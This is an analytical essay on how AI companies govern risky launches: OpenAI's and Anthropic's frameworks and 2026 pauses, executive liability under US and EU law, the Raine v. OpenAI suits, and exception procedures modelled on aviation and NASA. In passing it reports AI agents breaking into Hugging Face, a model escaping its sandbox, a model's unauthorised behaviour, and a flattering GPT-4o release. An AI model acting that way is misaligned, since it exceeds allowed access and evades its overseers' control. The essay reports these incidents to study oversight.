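Under its December 2023 framework, OpenAI scored the risk remaining after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. The company could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below, and could continue developing one only if it scored high or below. The April 2025 version dropped the low and medium levels and instead required a judgment of whether the safeguards for a dangerous capability were sufficient. It also stopped treating persuasion as one of the main catastrophic risks to track.

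For the most dangerous models, the new wording looks weaker. It required OpenAI to specify adequate safeguards before continuing development, which a company can do before anyone has built them. But a score of "high" also depended on the judgement of the people giving it, so the old rule may have been less strict than it sounds. We would need to know how OpenAI would have scored its recent models under the 2023 system to compare the two rules properly, and that evidence is missing.

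A framework also needs people to carry it out. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. They could both be partly right, since a company can move most of a team's staff elsewhere and keep the team's name. It would help to know how many people worked there before and after July, who now writes the reports on dangerous capabilities, and whether those people answer to a manager with a product to launch. Without these facts, the episode isn't good evidence that safeguards have eroded, but it is a reason to check whether they have.

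In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, but it doesn't seem to have published a new version by early December. On 1 September it declared that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and the announcement, *Path to Astra*, still linked to the April 2025 update as the framework in force. In October OpenAI published a major revision of a separate document, the Model Spec, described in CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The Model Spec covers how models should behave, not when the company may train or release them.

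Astra was the first real test of the Critical threshold, which had been theoretical until then, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. OpenAI declared that the model had crossed the threshold, when it could have decided that it fell just short. It then applied stronger safeguards, which Amelia Glaese, a vice president overseeing safety, said might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work". This counts against the idea that OpenAI drops its rules as soon as they become inconvenient.

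Since then the company has described new precautions in blog posts. In a November post, it reported that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools and has its strongest models look for ways out of the sandbox. These precautions are stricter than its practices before July, but it can drop a practice described in a blog post more quietly than a rule in its framework. In the same post, the company says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, whereas under the 2025 framework the group receives a report on every covered model. The new framework should show whether this is a change or only loose wording.

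### Stopping after something goes wrong

OpenAI was stricter in 2026 than its earlier record would suggest. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused much of its model development for two weeks. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August but held back some smaller experiments, according to Business Standard. It stopped again for 11 days after a model got out of its sandbox in September.

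On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. This looks like an improvement on 2025, when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, although its expert testers felt uneasy. It's one of the few known cases in which a product didn't ship after a company's own staff raised concerns. It's unclear from the public accounts whether a rule required the halt or the chief executive chose to listen.

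In these decisions, OpenAI tightened its precautions after each surprise, whereas NASA responded to each unpleasant surprise with the space shuttle's rubber seals by accepting more damage. But most of the pauses followed a public or embarrassing failure, and companies are usually careful just after an accident. A pause a year from now, after a long quiet period and with a rival about to launch, would be better evidence.

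### What Anthropic delayed in November

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that, according to the fuller accounts of it, announced two separate measures, one slowing the release of a model and the other slowing training. News reports disagreed about what was being slowed. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, referred to a release, while WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported a delay in training.

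Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said he would extend the delay if safety work hadn't progressed enough. The company also put off the general release of some frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Smaller research projects continue. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the pretraining delay as a pause in developing the next model, which is too broad. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

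Anthropic is using the time to move more than a hundred technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, and to build computing systems that make its models' weights harder to steal. It will also wait 14 days after training a more capable model before using it to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that no security or safety incident prompted the delay, which makes it different from OpenAI's pauses.

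In February, Anthropic said it couldn't promise to pause alone. Nine months later it delayed a model alone, though Deutscher reports that OpenAI announced a similar step a few hours afterwards. The two positions are in tension but compatible, because a company might withstand a six-week delay but not an indefinite one. But if Anthropic can withstand six weeks, it could put a limited delay of that kind into its policy. Amodei says the company hopes to formalise these steps over time. Until it does, the next chief executive could reverse them without changing a rule.

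Outsiders also have little way to check whether Anthropic delayed anything. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic itself decides when the work is good enough to resume. Anthropic's October share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, so the November essay was not entirely news. Tech Trenches still believes the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

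WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Many funds had to buy the shares that day because the company was joining major stock indexes, so the rise is only weak evidence that investors don't punish caution.

Stopping for six weeks would also offset only a small part of the recent speedup. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all progress stopped for six weeks, the company would still average about 1.8 times the earlier pace over a year. Lifland (2026) welcomes the essay in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

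METR's estimate may also lead to the next test of Anthropic's written rules. In April, Anthropic clarified that its threshold for automated research means doubling the overall rate of AI progress, not just the productivity of its researchers. This is probably harder to meet, since progress also depends on computing power. METR's figure seems close to the threshold, and METR's researchers attribute much of the speed-up to AI. But METR compared Anthropic with its own pace a year earlier, not with the years 2018 to 2024, and looked only at well-specified tasks, so the figure doesn't show that any model has met the threshold. If one does, Anthropic may have to submit its next Risk Report to outside review. If Anthropic redefined the threshold shortly before that happened, it would be much harder to explain the change as a result of learning.

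## Who is legally liable for an approved deployment

When a court awards damages over a product like Tarn's, the company usually pays them. An employer is generally liable for what its employees do in their jobs, whoever signed the launch papers, and the new AI safety laws also penalize the developer. A chief executive who approved the launch can be personally liable too, but that takes more proof, and the company or its insurer often covers the cost. The signature can still matter a great deal to an injured customer because it helps determine whether the company owes punitive damages.

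### What it costs to break a published safety rule

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) reports that under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million each time it fails to follow its own safety framework. A developer counts as large if it had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and has trained, or begun training, a model with 10^26 or more computing operations. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. But the company doesn't have to name the person who decides, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

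Tarn could be penalized under this law for two of its four ways of launching early. Launching after forty-one tests when its framework requires sixty breaks the framework, and an exception signed by the chief executive helps only if the framework allows exceptions. Skipping the review also breaks it. Overriding the reviewers after all sixty tests is legal because the framework leaves the decision to the chief executive. Rewriting the framework on Saturday is also legal, as long as Tarn publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company therefore risks a penalty for breaking a precise promise, but not for replacing it with a vaguer one that still covers the required topics.

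The penalty is small for companies of this size. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum for a single violation is less than a day's revenue. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, or about 11 days' worth. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2026.

| Measure | What it requires on internal responsibility | Maximum penalty |
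|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published account of how the company reviews risks before deployment or extensive internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A more detailed framework than California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Systemic risk management, with defined roles and enough resources under the Code | 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
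| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |

### Four jobs under the European code

The Code of Practice is more specific than the American laws are about who is responsible for what. A company that signs it must define responsibility for systemic risks at every level of the company, and can do so by filling four roles. A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages the risks. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their teams create. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and can't also run research or product development. An internal auditor or someone similar checks whether the arrangements work.

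The monitoring role brings a senior person with no product to launch into release discussions. But the Code does not give that person a veto, so a company can comply even if its chief executive approves every release alone, as OpenAI's does.

Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Kodama and Chen note that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before its release. A company that allowed one week, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o before the Code existed, would now find it harder to argue that its testers had enough time. Signatories must also let staff challenge decisions about risk, keep risk managers independent, and give them incentives to estimate risks correctly.

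Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is optional, but companies that decline, such as Meta, have to show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. In either case, the Commission fines the company for violations, and a chief risk officer who ignored a warning owes nothing under the Act.

### A promise without a penalty

In September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary, and no statute lets an official punish a company for breaking it. Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

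A voluntary promise can get a company into legal trouble if it misleads people. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 14 October eight state attorneys general filed suits accusing OpenAI mainly of making unfounded safety claims. The states cite, among other things, OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Nobody could have sued OpenAI simply for breaking that pledge, but the states can use the broken pledge as evidence that the company deceived its customers. A signatory that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it might face a similar claim.

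Iowa also brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. This claim is unusual because it concerns something the company approved for its own purposes, while the others mostly concern products that customers use. None of the eight states has yet proved its case.

### What directors and officers owe their company

OpenAI's and Anthropic's main businesses are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs what their directors owe them. Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. In *Caremark* (1996), the state's Court of Chancery said that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings them the information they need. Under later decisions, directors breach this duty if they never try to set up such a system or if they knowingly ignore its warnings, but not just by making a bad decision. The judge in *Caremark*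 thought this might be the hardest kind of claim in corporate law to win.

Suing directors for failed oversight became somewhat easier in 2019 with *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Three people had died after eating listeria-contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries. Shareholders sued, alleging that the company's board had no committee on food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. The managers knew a good deal about the contamination, but the board's minutes showed no regular discussion of it. Delaware's Supreme Court let the suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only food.

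The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee directly responsible for aircraft safety. Shareholders also alleged that the directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem and didn't ask whether the aircraft should keep flying. The court let the claims against the directors proceed, and the parties settled for $237.5 million.

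An AI developer's directors could argue that these cases don't apply to them, because food and aircraft safety are regulated in detail, whereas courts have usually refused to hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors over losses on subprime mortgages for roughly this reason. SB 53 weakens the argument for AI, because a launch that breaks a company's framework now also breaks the law. A board that never asked whether its company followed the framework would resemble Blue Bell's board more than Citigroup's.

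The information a board receives can help or hurt its directors in a shareholder lawsuit. Anthropic's directors automatically get the staff's criticism of each Risk Report, so a shareholder would struggle to claim that they had no reporting system. But if they ignored a serious criticism, the shareholder would have a document proving that they had received it. OpenAI's directors can demand reports from management, and a shareholder would want to know how often they did.

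Officers have a similar duty. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers must watch for problems in their own areas and report serious ones upwards. The defendant was the company's head of human resources, whom shareholders accused of ignoring sexual harassment. By the same reasoning, Tarn's head of safety might have to take a serious warning to the board even if the chief executive had already accepted the risk. But the McDonald's suit failed within weeks because the court found that the directors had responded to the warnings, so they were entitled to decide whether the company should sue the officer.

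These duties do little for people outside the company. When shareholders win a lawsuit over a breach of these duties, the money goes to the company, not to people who were harmed, such as a family whose child got sick.

### Convicting an executive who didn't know

American food and drug law goes much further. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, over rodent contamination of food in a Baltimore warehouse. Acme had about 36,000 employees, and Park had delegated sanitation to others. But he had known of problems at another warehouse, and the regulator had written to him about this one. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors had to show only that his position gave him authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he failed to do so. He could have defended himself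 by showing that he was powerless to fix it.

Park's fine was $50 on each of five counts, but later defendants have received harsher sentences. After a salmonella outbreak in 2010, a judge sentenced two egg company executives, Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, to three months in prison each, although prosecutors didn't claim either had known the eggs were contaminated. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

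Tarn's chief executive faces no equivalent liability. The doctrine depends on a statute that makes the underlying violation a crime without proof of intent, but SB 53 provides only for civil penalties against the developer. A legislature could extend the doctrine to AI, but it would have to specify what executives must prevent. Keeping rodents out of a warehouse is a much clearer standard than maintaining adequate safeguards against a biological attack. Under a vague standard, an executive could go to prison for a reasonable judgement that turned out badly.

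### Who pays the executive's bill

An executive who loses a civil case may not have to pay personally. Delaware lets a company cover an officer's legal costs, settlements and damages in suits by outsiders if the officer acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct served the company. When the suit is on the company's own behalf, the company can generally reimburse only legal costs, since otherwise it would be paying damages to itself. Insurance can cover the rest, as in the Boeing settlement, where the directors' insurers paid the whole $237.5 million.

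Insurance policies typically exclude deliberate fraud, but often only after a court has established it in a final ruling. Shareholders therefore have a reason to settle before that ruling, to get access to the insurance money, and so does the executive, to avoid a finding that would cancel the cover.

*Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found 13 cases in about 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or settlements from their own pockets. Outside directors are less exposed than a chief executive who approves a launch, and some cases may have stayed private. Still, the figure suggests that personal payment is too rare to worry most directors much.

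Without this protection, few people would join the board of an AI developer, because they could lose their home over one mistaken vote. Those who did join might be reckless or have nothing to lose. A lawsuit also takes up an executive's time and hurts their reputation, and insurance can't restore either. But damages make an approver careful mostly because the company would be angry at having to pay them.

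### Why injured people look for a senior signature

Punitive damages punish the wrongdoer rather than compensate the victim. To win them in California, a plaintiff must show malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for ordinary damages. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety.

Under section 3294(b) of California's Civil Code, a company generally owes punitive damages for an employee's act only if an officer, director or managing agent authorised the act, ratified it, personally acted with malice, or knowingly employed someone unfit in conscious disregard of others' safety. Ratifying an act means approving it afterwards, for example by learning what happened and letting it continue.

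Suppose a jury decides that Tarn's launch caused $5 million of harm. If a junior engineer had secretly switched off a safeguard, Tarn might owe only the $5 million. If the chief executive had approved switching it off, knowing that people would probably get hurt, the jury might add $15 million in punitive damages. Tarn's insurer could cover the $5 million but not the punitive damages, because California doesn't allow insurance against them. This is one of the few parts of the system where a senior person's approval directly increases what the company has to pay.

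A California case about the Ford Pinto shows how such proof can work. Richard Grimshaw, a teenager, was severely burned when a car rear-ended the Pinto he was riding in and ruptured its fuel tank. Harley Copp, who had run Ford's crash tests, testified that top managers went ahead with the car even though they knew the tank was vulnerable and could be fixed cheaply. In 1981 an appeals court upheld about $2.5 million in compensation for Grimshaw and $3.5 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge had cut from $125 million. The most important evidence was what the managers knew when they approved the design, and a plaintiff would look for the same kind of evidence in an AI company's launch documents.

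In California, a company probably couldn't avoid this rule by having junior staff approve its riskiest releases. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the state's Supreme Court defined managing agents as employees with substantial authority over decisions that ultimately determine company policy, and held that a manager responsible for eight convenience stores qualified. Anyone who can release a model to millions of people should qualify too. This definition makes it harder for a company to escape punishment by delegating, as the players in Zurich did.

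### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August, claiming wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that OpenAI had technology to block certain conversations and used it to protect copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

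They also allege that Altman brought forward the release of GPT-4o and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test it. If that is true, Altman could be personally liable, since an officer is liable for wrongs that he directs or takes part in, though not merely for holding the office. Because he is an officer, his conduct could also satisfy section 3294(b) and expose OpenAI to punitive damages.

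To win punitive damages, the Raines would need clear and convincing evidence that he, or another senior person, knew of a serious danger to users like their son and consciously disregarded it. Proving that he approved a hurried launch wouldn't be enough, because an executive who sincerely thought a week of testing was adequate may have been careless without being malicious. Most of those tests looked for catastrophic risks, so a longer schedule might not have revealed how the model would respond to a suicidal teenager over several months. Evidence about what OpenAI's leaders learned after the launch could be more useful. If they knew such conversations were happening and left the product as it was, the Raines could argue that those leaders had ratified the harm.

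OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer to the suit, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had bypassed its safety measures and broken its terms of use, and that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used the product. A jury might find that much of this is true and still decide that a safer design would have saved him.

OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If a court agrees, the strict liability claims probably fail. Under strict liability, a maker can owe damages for a defective product even if its staff were careful. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines call ChatGPT defective because it wasn't as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. If only the negligence claims were left, the Raines would have to show that OpenAI failed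 to take reasonable care. Internal warnings and the reasons for approving the launch would then matter even more.

Courts haven't resolved the question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a similar Florida case over a chatbot, the judge let design claims proceed, but the parties settled before any ruling on the merits of those claims, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. AI companies may also claim protection under the First Amendment or Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. In June 2026, a California judge rejected both defences in a case against Meta and YouTube because the jury had evidence that Instagram's design caused harm regardless of content. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) reports that Meta expects to win on appeal.

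On 30 January 2026 a judge ordered the Raines' case coordinated with about a dozen others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle the shared evidence and legal questions, but it is not a ruling on who is right. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, and whether ChatGPT is a product remained a central question, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expects the litigation to last for years.

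Two other cases show how little courts have decided about the liability of individual leaders. In the Florida case, the judge kept Character.AI's co-founders as defendants because of their personal involvement in the product, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring the suit. That ruling was about whether the court had power over them, not whether they had done wrong. In April 2026 a federal judge let a suit over a murder and suicide proceed against OpenAI, Altman and some employees. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) explains that the judge decided only that a related state case didn't displace the federal one.

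### Naming the responsible person in advance

In all these lawsuits, the parties have to work out afterwards who decided what, whereas British financial regulators try to settle this beforehand. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Since 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required each senior manager at a bank to have a regulator's approval and a written statement of his or her responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can punish the manager if it proves that he or she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

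In a case that closely resembles a risky software release, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018, and many of them couldn't use their accounts. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had relied on a supplier's assurances that the system was ready. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to check those assurances. Regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million. Abarca's fine established that a named person can't simply accept someone else's word that a system is ready.

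Britain's Financial Conduct Authority forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their employees. Under a similar rule for AI, even a modest fine would matter to the person who approved a deployment, whereas a much larger one might not if the company could reimburse it.

The evidence that the regime changed conduct is encouraging but weak. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated it in 2020, most of the firms and managers surveyed thought that it had improved behaviour, but they had reason to tell their regulator so. The regime's effect is also hard to isolate, because there was no comparable group of British banks outside it and banks had been under pressure to behave better since the crisis. Regulators have fined few managers, which could mean that the regime deters misconduct or that misconduct is hard to prove.

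The United States took a narrower approach after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify its financial reports and take responsibility for the controls behind them. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can get up to 20 years in prison, but prosecutors must prove that the executive knew it was false. Richard Scrushy, head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under the act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud.

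*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that companies manipulated their accounting less after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but did more to change their reported profits through business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The certificate covers whether the accounts are accurate, not whether a decision was wise. The study can't separate the effect of certification from the effects of the act's other rules or the scandals that led to it.

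Certification would carry a similar risk at an AI developer. If Tarn's chief executive had to certify that the testers had finished all sixty tests, the testers probably would finish them, but they might also choose easier ones. A duty like the British one, to take reasonable steps, would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, but it would leave more room for argument about what was reasonable. The British model also has an advantage for a company with several approvers, because each has to say in advance which part of the decision they are responsible for.

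### Whether leaders stop writing things down

Executives have a reason to avoid writing memos that could lose them a lawsuit. Plaintiffs in the coordinated cases will seek OpenAI's internal safety evaluations, its attempts to break its own safeguards and any record of known risks, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Diane Beaver suspected that other Pentagon lawyers avoided written opinions for a similar reason.

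There is better evidence from Google. In a 2024 antitrust ruling, Judge Amit Mehta said that he was "taken aback" by how far the company had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. For years Google had deleted many employees' chats after 24 hours unless they chose to save them, and it had trained staff to avoid certain words. Mehta imposed no sanction for this, partly because he didn't need one to rule against Google. Companies do respond to legal risk by limiting the records they leave, though the case doesn't show that a chief executive would stop recording approvals altogether.

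Some invented figures show how strong the temptation to leave doubts unrecorded could be. Suppose Tarn faces a 10 per cent chance of a $20 million lawsuit over its launch, and a memo listing the reviewers' doubts would raise its chance of losing from 30 to 60 per cent. Writing the memo would then cost Tarn an expected 0.1 × 0.3 × $20 million, or $600,000. If the law required the memo and a regulator noticed half of all missing ones, the penalty for leaving it out would have to exceed $1.2 million to remove the temptation, which is somewhat above California's maximum of $1 million.

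But a memo can also help the company. National Law Review argues that developers with thorough, documented safety testing will be in a much stronger position in court, and that a paper trail "will make or break a company". If the reviewers raised a concern and Tarn investigated it properly, the memo is Tarn's best evidence against a claim of conscious disregard. The memo is dangerous to Tarn if it records a serious warning and no response.

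Missing records can also count against leaders. Blue Bell's directors faced possible liability partly because their minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety, and a British senior manager who wants to prove reasonable steps needs some record of having taken them. A rule that penalises only harm gives leaders a reason to keep fewer records, but a duty to take care and keep records makes that risky. Under either rule, executives might still ask lawyers to run their safety reviews so that the most candid documents stay confidential.

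### Liability after compliance

A new AI law could also reduce the approver's liability. If a regulator has approved the tests and the company has passed them, the company's lawyers will argue that it did everything that could reasonably be expected. American courts usually treat safety rules as a minimum, so they can still find a company negligent even if it followed the rules. But Congress can change this. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that, under the medical device law, federal approval of a device blocked most state-law injury claims about its safety. A year later it let a patient sue over a prescription drug, partly because the drug law had no similar provision.

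In his proposal of 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei wants AI safety rules to supplement existing tort law, so that companies remain liable even if they follow the rules, according to Infocom. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. That is hard to reconcile with the draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, which CNA reported in October would override certain state laws, including some in California. Removing a state's safety rules wouldn't necessarily remove people's right to sue, but a bill that did both would leave victims much worse off.

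Even when a developer is liable for harm, its compliance with government requirements can count in its favour. Punitive damages would be hard to win against a company that followed every rule in good faith, because a plaintiff would struggle to show that its leaders consciously disregarded a danger. This partly answers the fair objection that a developer shouldn't pay for harm after doing everything the government asked.

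Regulators can write tests only for dangers they have thought of. The update that made GPT-4o flatter users, for example, passed OpenAI's standard checks. If passing the required tests ended a company's liability, Tarn's chief executive would have little legal reason to listen to a tester who still felt uneasy after the sixtieth test.

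## Procedures that keep exceptions limited and answerable

If a company forbids every exception, staff facing a deadline will bypass the rule or persuade someone to rewrite it, leaving no record of an exception to check. An exception procedure gives staff a legitimate way to ask for one. It should keep each exception small and short, and require someone to explain it afterwards. Airlines and NASA have long used such procedures. AI developers have adopted some of the same safeguards and promised others.

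### What a good exception needs

The person asking for an exception should write down why the risk is acceptable, but people often explain the delay instead. Tarn's chief executive can learn from "the contractor was late" why nineteen tests are missing, but not what those tests might have found. A better reason depends on a fact that someone can check later, such as a limit on who can use the model.

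The exception also needs an owner until it ends. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends a "risk owner", someone personally responsible for managing a particular risk. The owner needs the authority to switch the product off, because otherwise they would be held responsible for a risk they can do little to control. If the owner changes jobs, the company has to name a successor before they leave.

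An expiry date ends an exception unless someone renews it. Without one, an exception can stay in force for years without review. When the shuttle Columbia was lost, NASA had more than 3,000 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle, and the accident board found that NASA hadn't reviewed over a third of them in ten years. But an expiry date achieves little if renewal is easy. NASA's Lawrence Mulloy had to lift a constraint on the shuttle's boosters before each flight, and he did so six times in a row.

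A second signature should come from someone outside the product line, whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch. The signature adds little if the head of product controls the signer's budget.

A register lists all of a company's exceptions in one place. An approver who sees one request at a time may not notice that three products with late tests all rely on the same monitor. But a register can't include lapses that nobody has noticed, such as the period of about 11 months when Anthropic's biological weapons filters didn't run on contractors' chats.

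Anthropic has something close to a register of exceptions. It must track noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described in a Risk Report and report them, usually in the next report, which may be months away. It must also try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. That duty doesn't cover temporary changes, and Anthropic doesn't define how long a temporary change can last.

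Finally, a company can decide in advance how many exceptions will trigger a review. Suppose Tarn makes 40 releases a year and considers it normal to grant exceptions for 5 per cent of them, or two a year. If it reviews its practice whenever the year's count reaches five, and exceptions are independent, it will hold an unnecessary review in about one year in 20. If the true rate triples to 15 per cent, the count will reach five in about three years out of four. Managers can keep the count down by covering several products with one exception or by loosening the rule, so reviewers need to look at rule changes too.

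### Aircraft that fly with broken parts

Airliners often take off with some equipment out of order. For each type of aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration publishes a master list of equipment that is allowed to be broken during a flight. Each airline then writes its own minimum equipment list, which can be stricter than the master list but not looser. Any other equipment that affects airworthiness has to work.

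Most listed faults have a repair deadline of three, ten or 120 days. Airlines with the regulator's permission can extend the two shorter deadlines themselves, but not the 120-day one, and they must tell the regulator within 24 hours. Mechanics label the broken item so the next crew knows about it, and the captain can still refuse to fly.

The most useful feature for an AI developer is that engineers and regulators decide which faults are tolerable before any passengers are waiting. Tarn could likewise set its exceptions in January. It might allow a launch to existing customers for ten days without tests in minor languages, but never without a test of the switch that turns the model off. If someone asked to skip a test on a Friday evening in June, the chief executive would only have to look up whether the rules allowed it.

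Airlines have kept a good safety record while using these lists. No large American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. This is consistent with limited deferrals being safe but doesn't prove it, because airlines were also improving in other ways and no comparison group repairs everything before flying.

Minimum equipment lists have failed in individual cases. In 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767 took off with blank fuel gauges, which its list didn't allow, and ran out of fuel mid-flight. The 767 was a new aircraft, and its list had changed so often that crews relied on maintenance staff to clear flights. The captain believed they had cleared his. He glided the aircraft to a safe landing.

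A more serious failure came in Madrid in 2008. Before a Spanair flight, the crew found that the heater on a temperature probe was running on the ground, when it should have been off. Mechanics disconnected it, since the list allowed flight without the heater if no ice was expected. The crew then forgot to set the flaps and slats for take-off, the alarm that should have warned them didn't sound, and 154 people died. Spanish investigators thought the same relay might have caused both the heater and the alarm to fail, but they couldn't establish this. The mechanics had dealt with a symptom that the list covered, but they hadn't found its cause. At Tarn, the equivalent would be to grant an exception for a late test without asking whether a breakdown in the monitoring system had caused the delay.

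### NASA's independent engineers

After the Columbia accident, the investigation board recommended that NASA create a separate technical authority that would set technical requirements and be the only body allowed to waive them. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. NASA created such an authority and later reorganised it, placing much of it with engineering and safety staff at its centres, who report separately from programme managers.

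Before accepting a risk to human life, NASA now requires the technical authorities to concur, the people taking the risk or their representatives to consent, and the responsible manager to formally accept the risk. An AI developer would struggle to get consent from everyone its model might harm, which is a reason to be stricter about the other two approvals.

NASA also has a formal dissent process for serious disagreements. The two sides write down the facts they agree on and their differing positions, then take the dispute to the next level of management. A dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's administrator. Having to agree on the facts stops a manager from summarising the objection in a weaker form.

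The process had a public test in June 2006. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some foam on its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor didn't appeal, because the crew could take shelter on the International Space Station if the foam damaged the shuttle. Griffin argued that waiting would create more schedule pressure later. Discovery flew in July and landed safely.

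This override was much better than most of those at AI companies because the public knew who had objected, who had decided, and their reasons. The dissent didn't stop the launch, and the safe landing doesn't show that Griffin was right. All 22 shuttle flights after Columbia returned safely, but that alone can't rule out a risk of about 13 per cent per flight of losing the shuttle. The reforms also didn't solve the engineering problem at once. On the first of those flights, in 2005, a large piece of foam broke off the tank but missed the shuttle, and NASA stopped flying for almost a year.

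### Tarn's exception, filled in

The record below is for Tarn's Monday launch, with the last nineteen safeguard tests two weeks late.

| Entry | What Tarn wrote |
|---|---|
| Rule not met | Testers must finish sixty safeguard tests before release. They have finished forty-one. |
| Permission | Release on Monday 1 March to 1,000 customers whose identities Tarn has checked, without web browsing |
| Why the tests are late | The outside biologists who run them were unavailable until 1 March |
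| Why the risk is acceptable | All forty-one attacks failed. The other nineteen are spread over long conversations, so Tarn will end every conversation after ten messages. |
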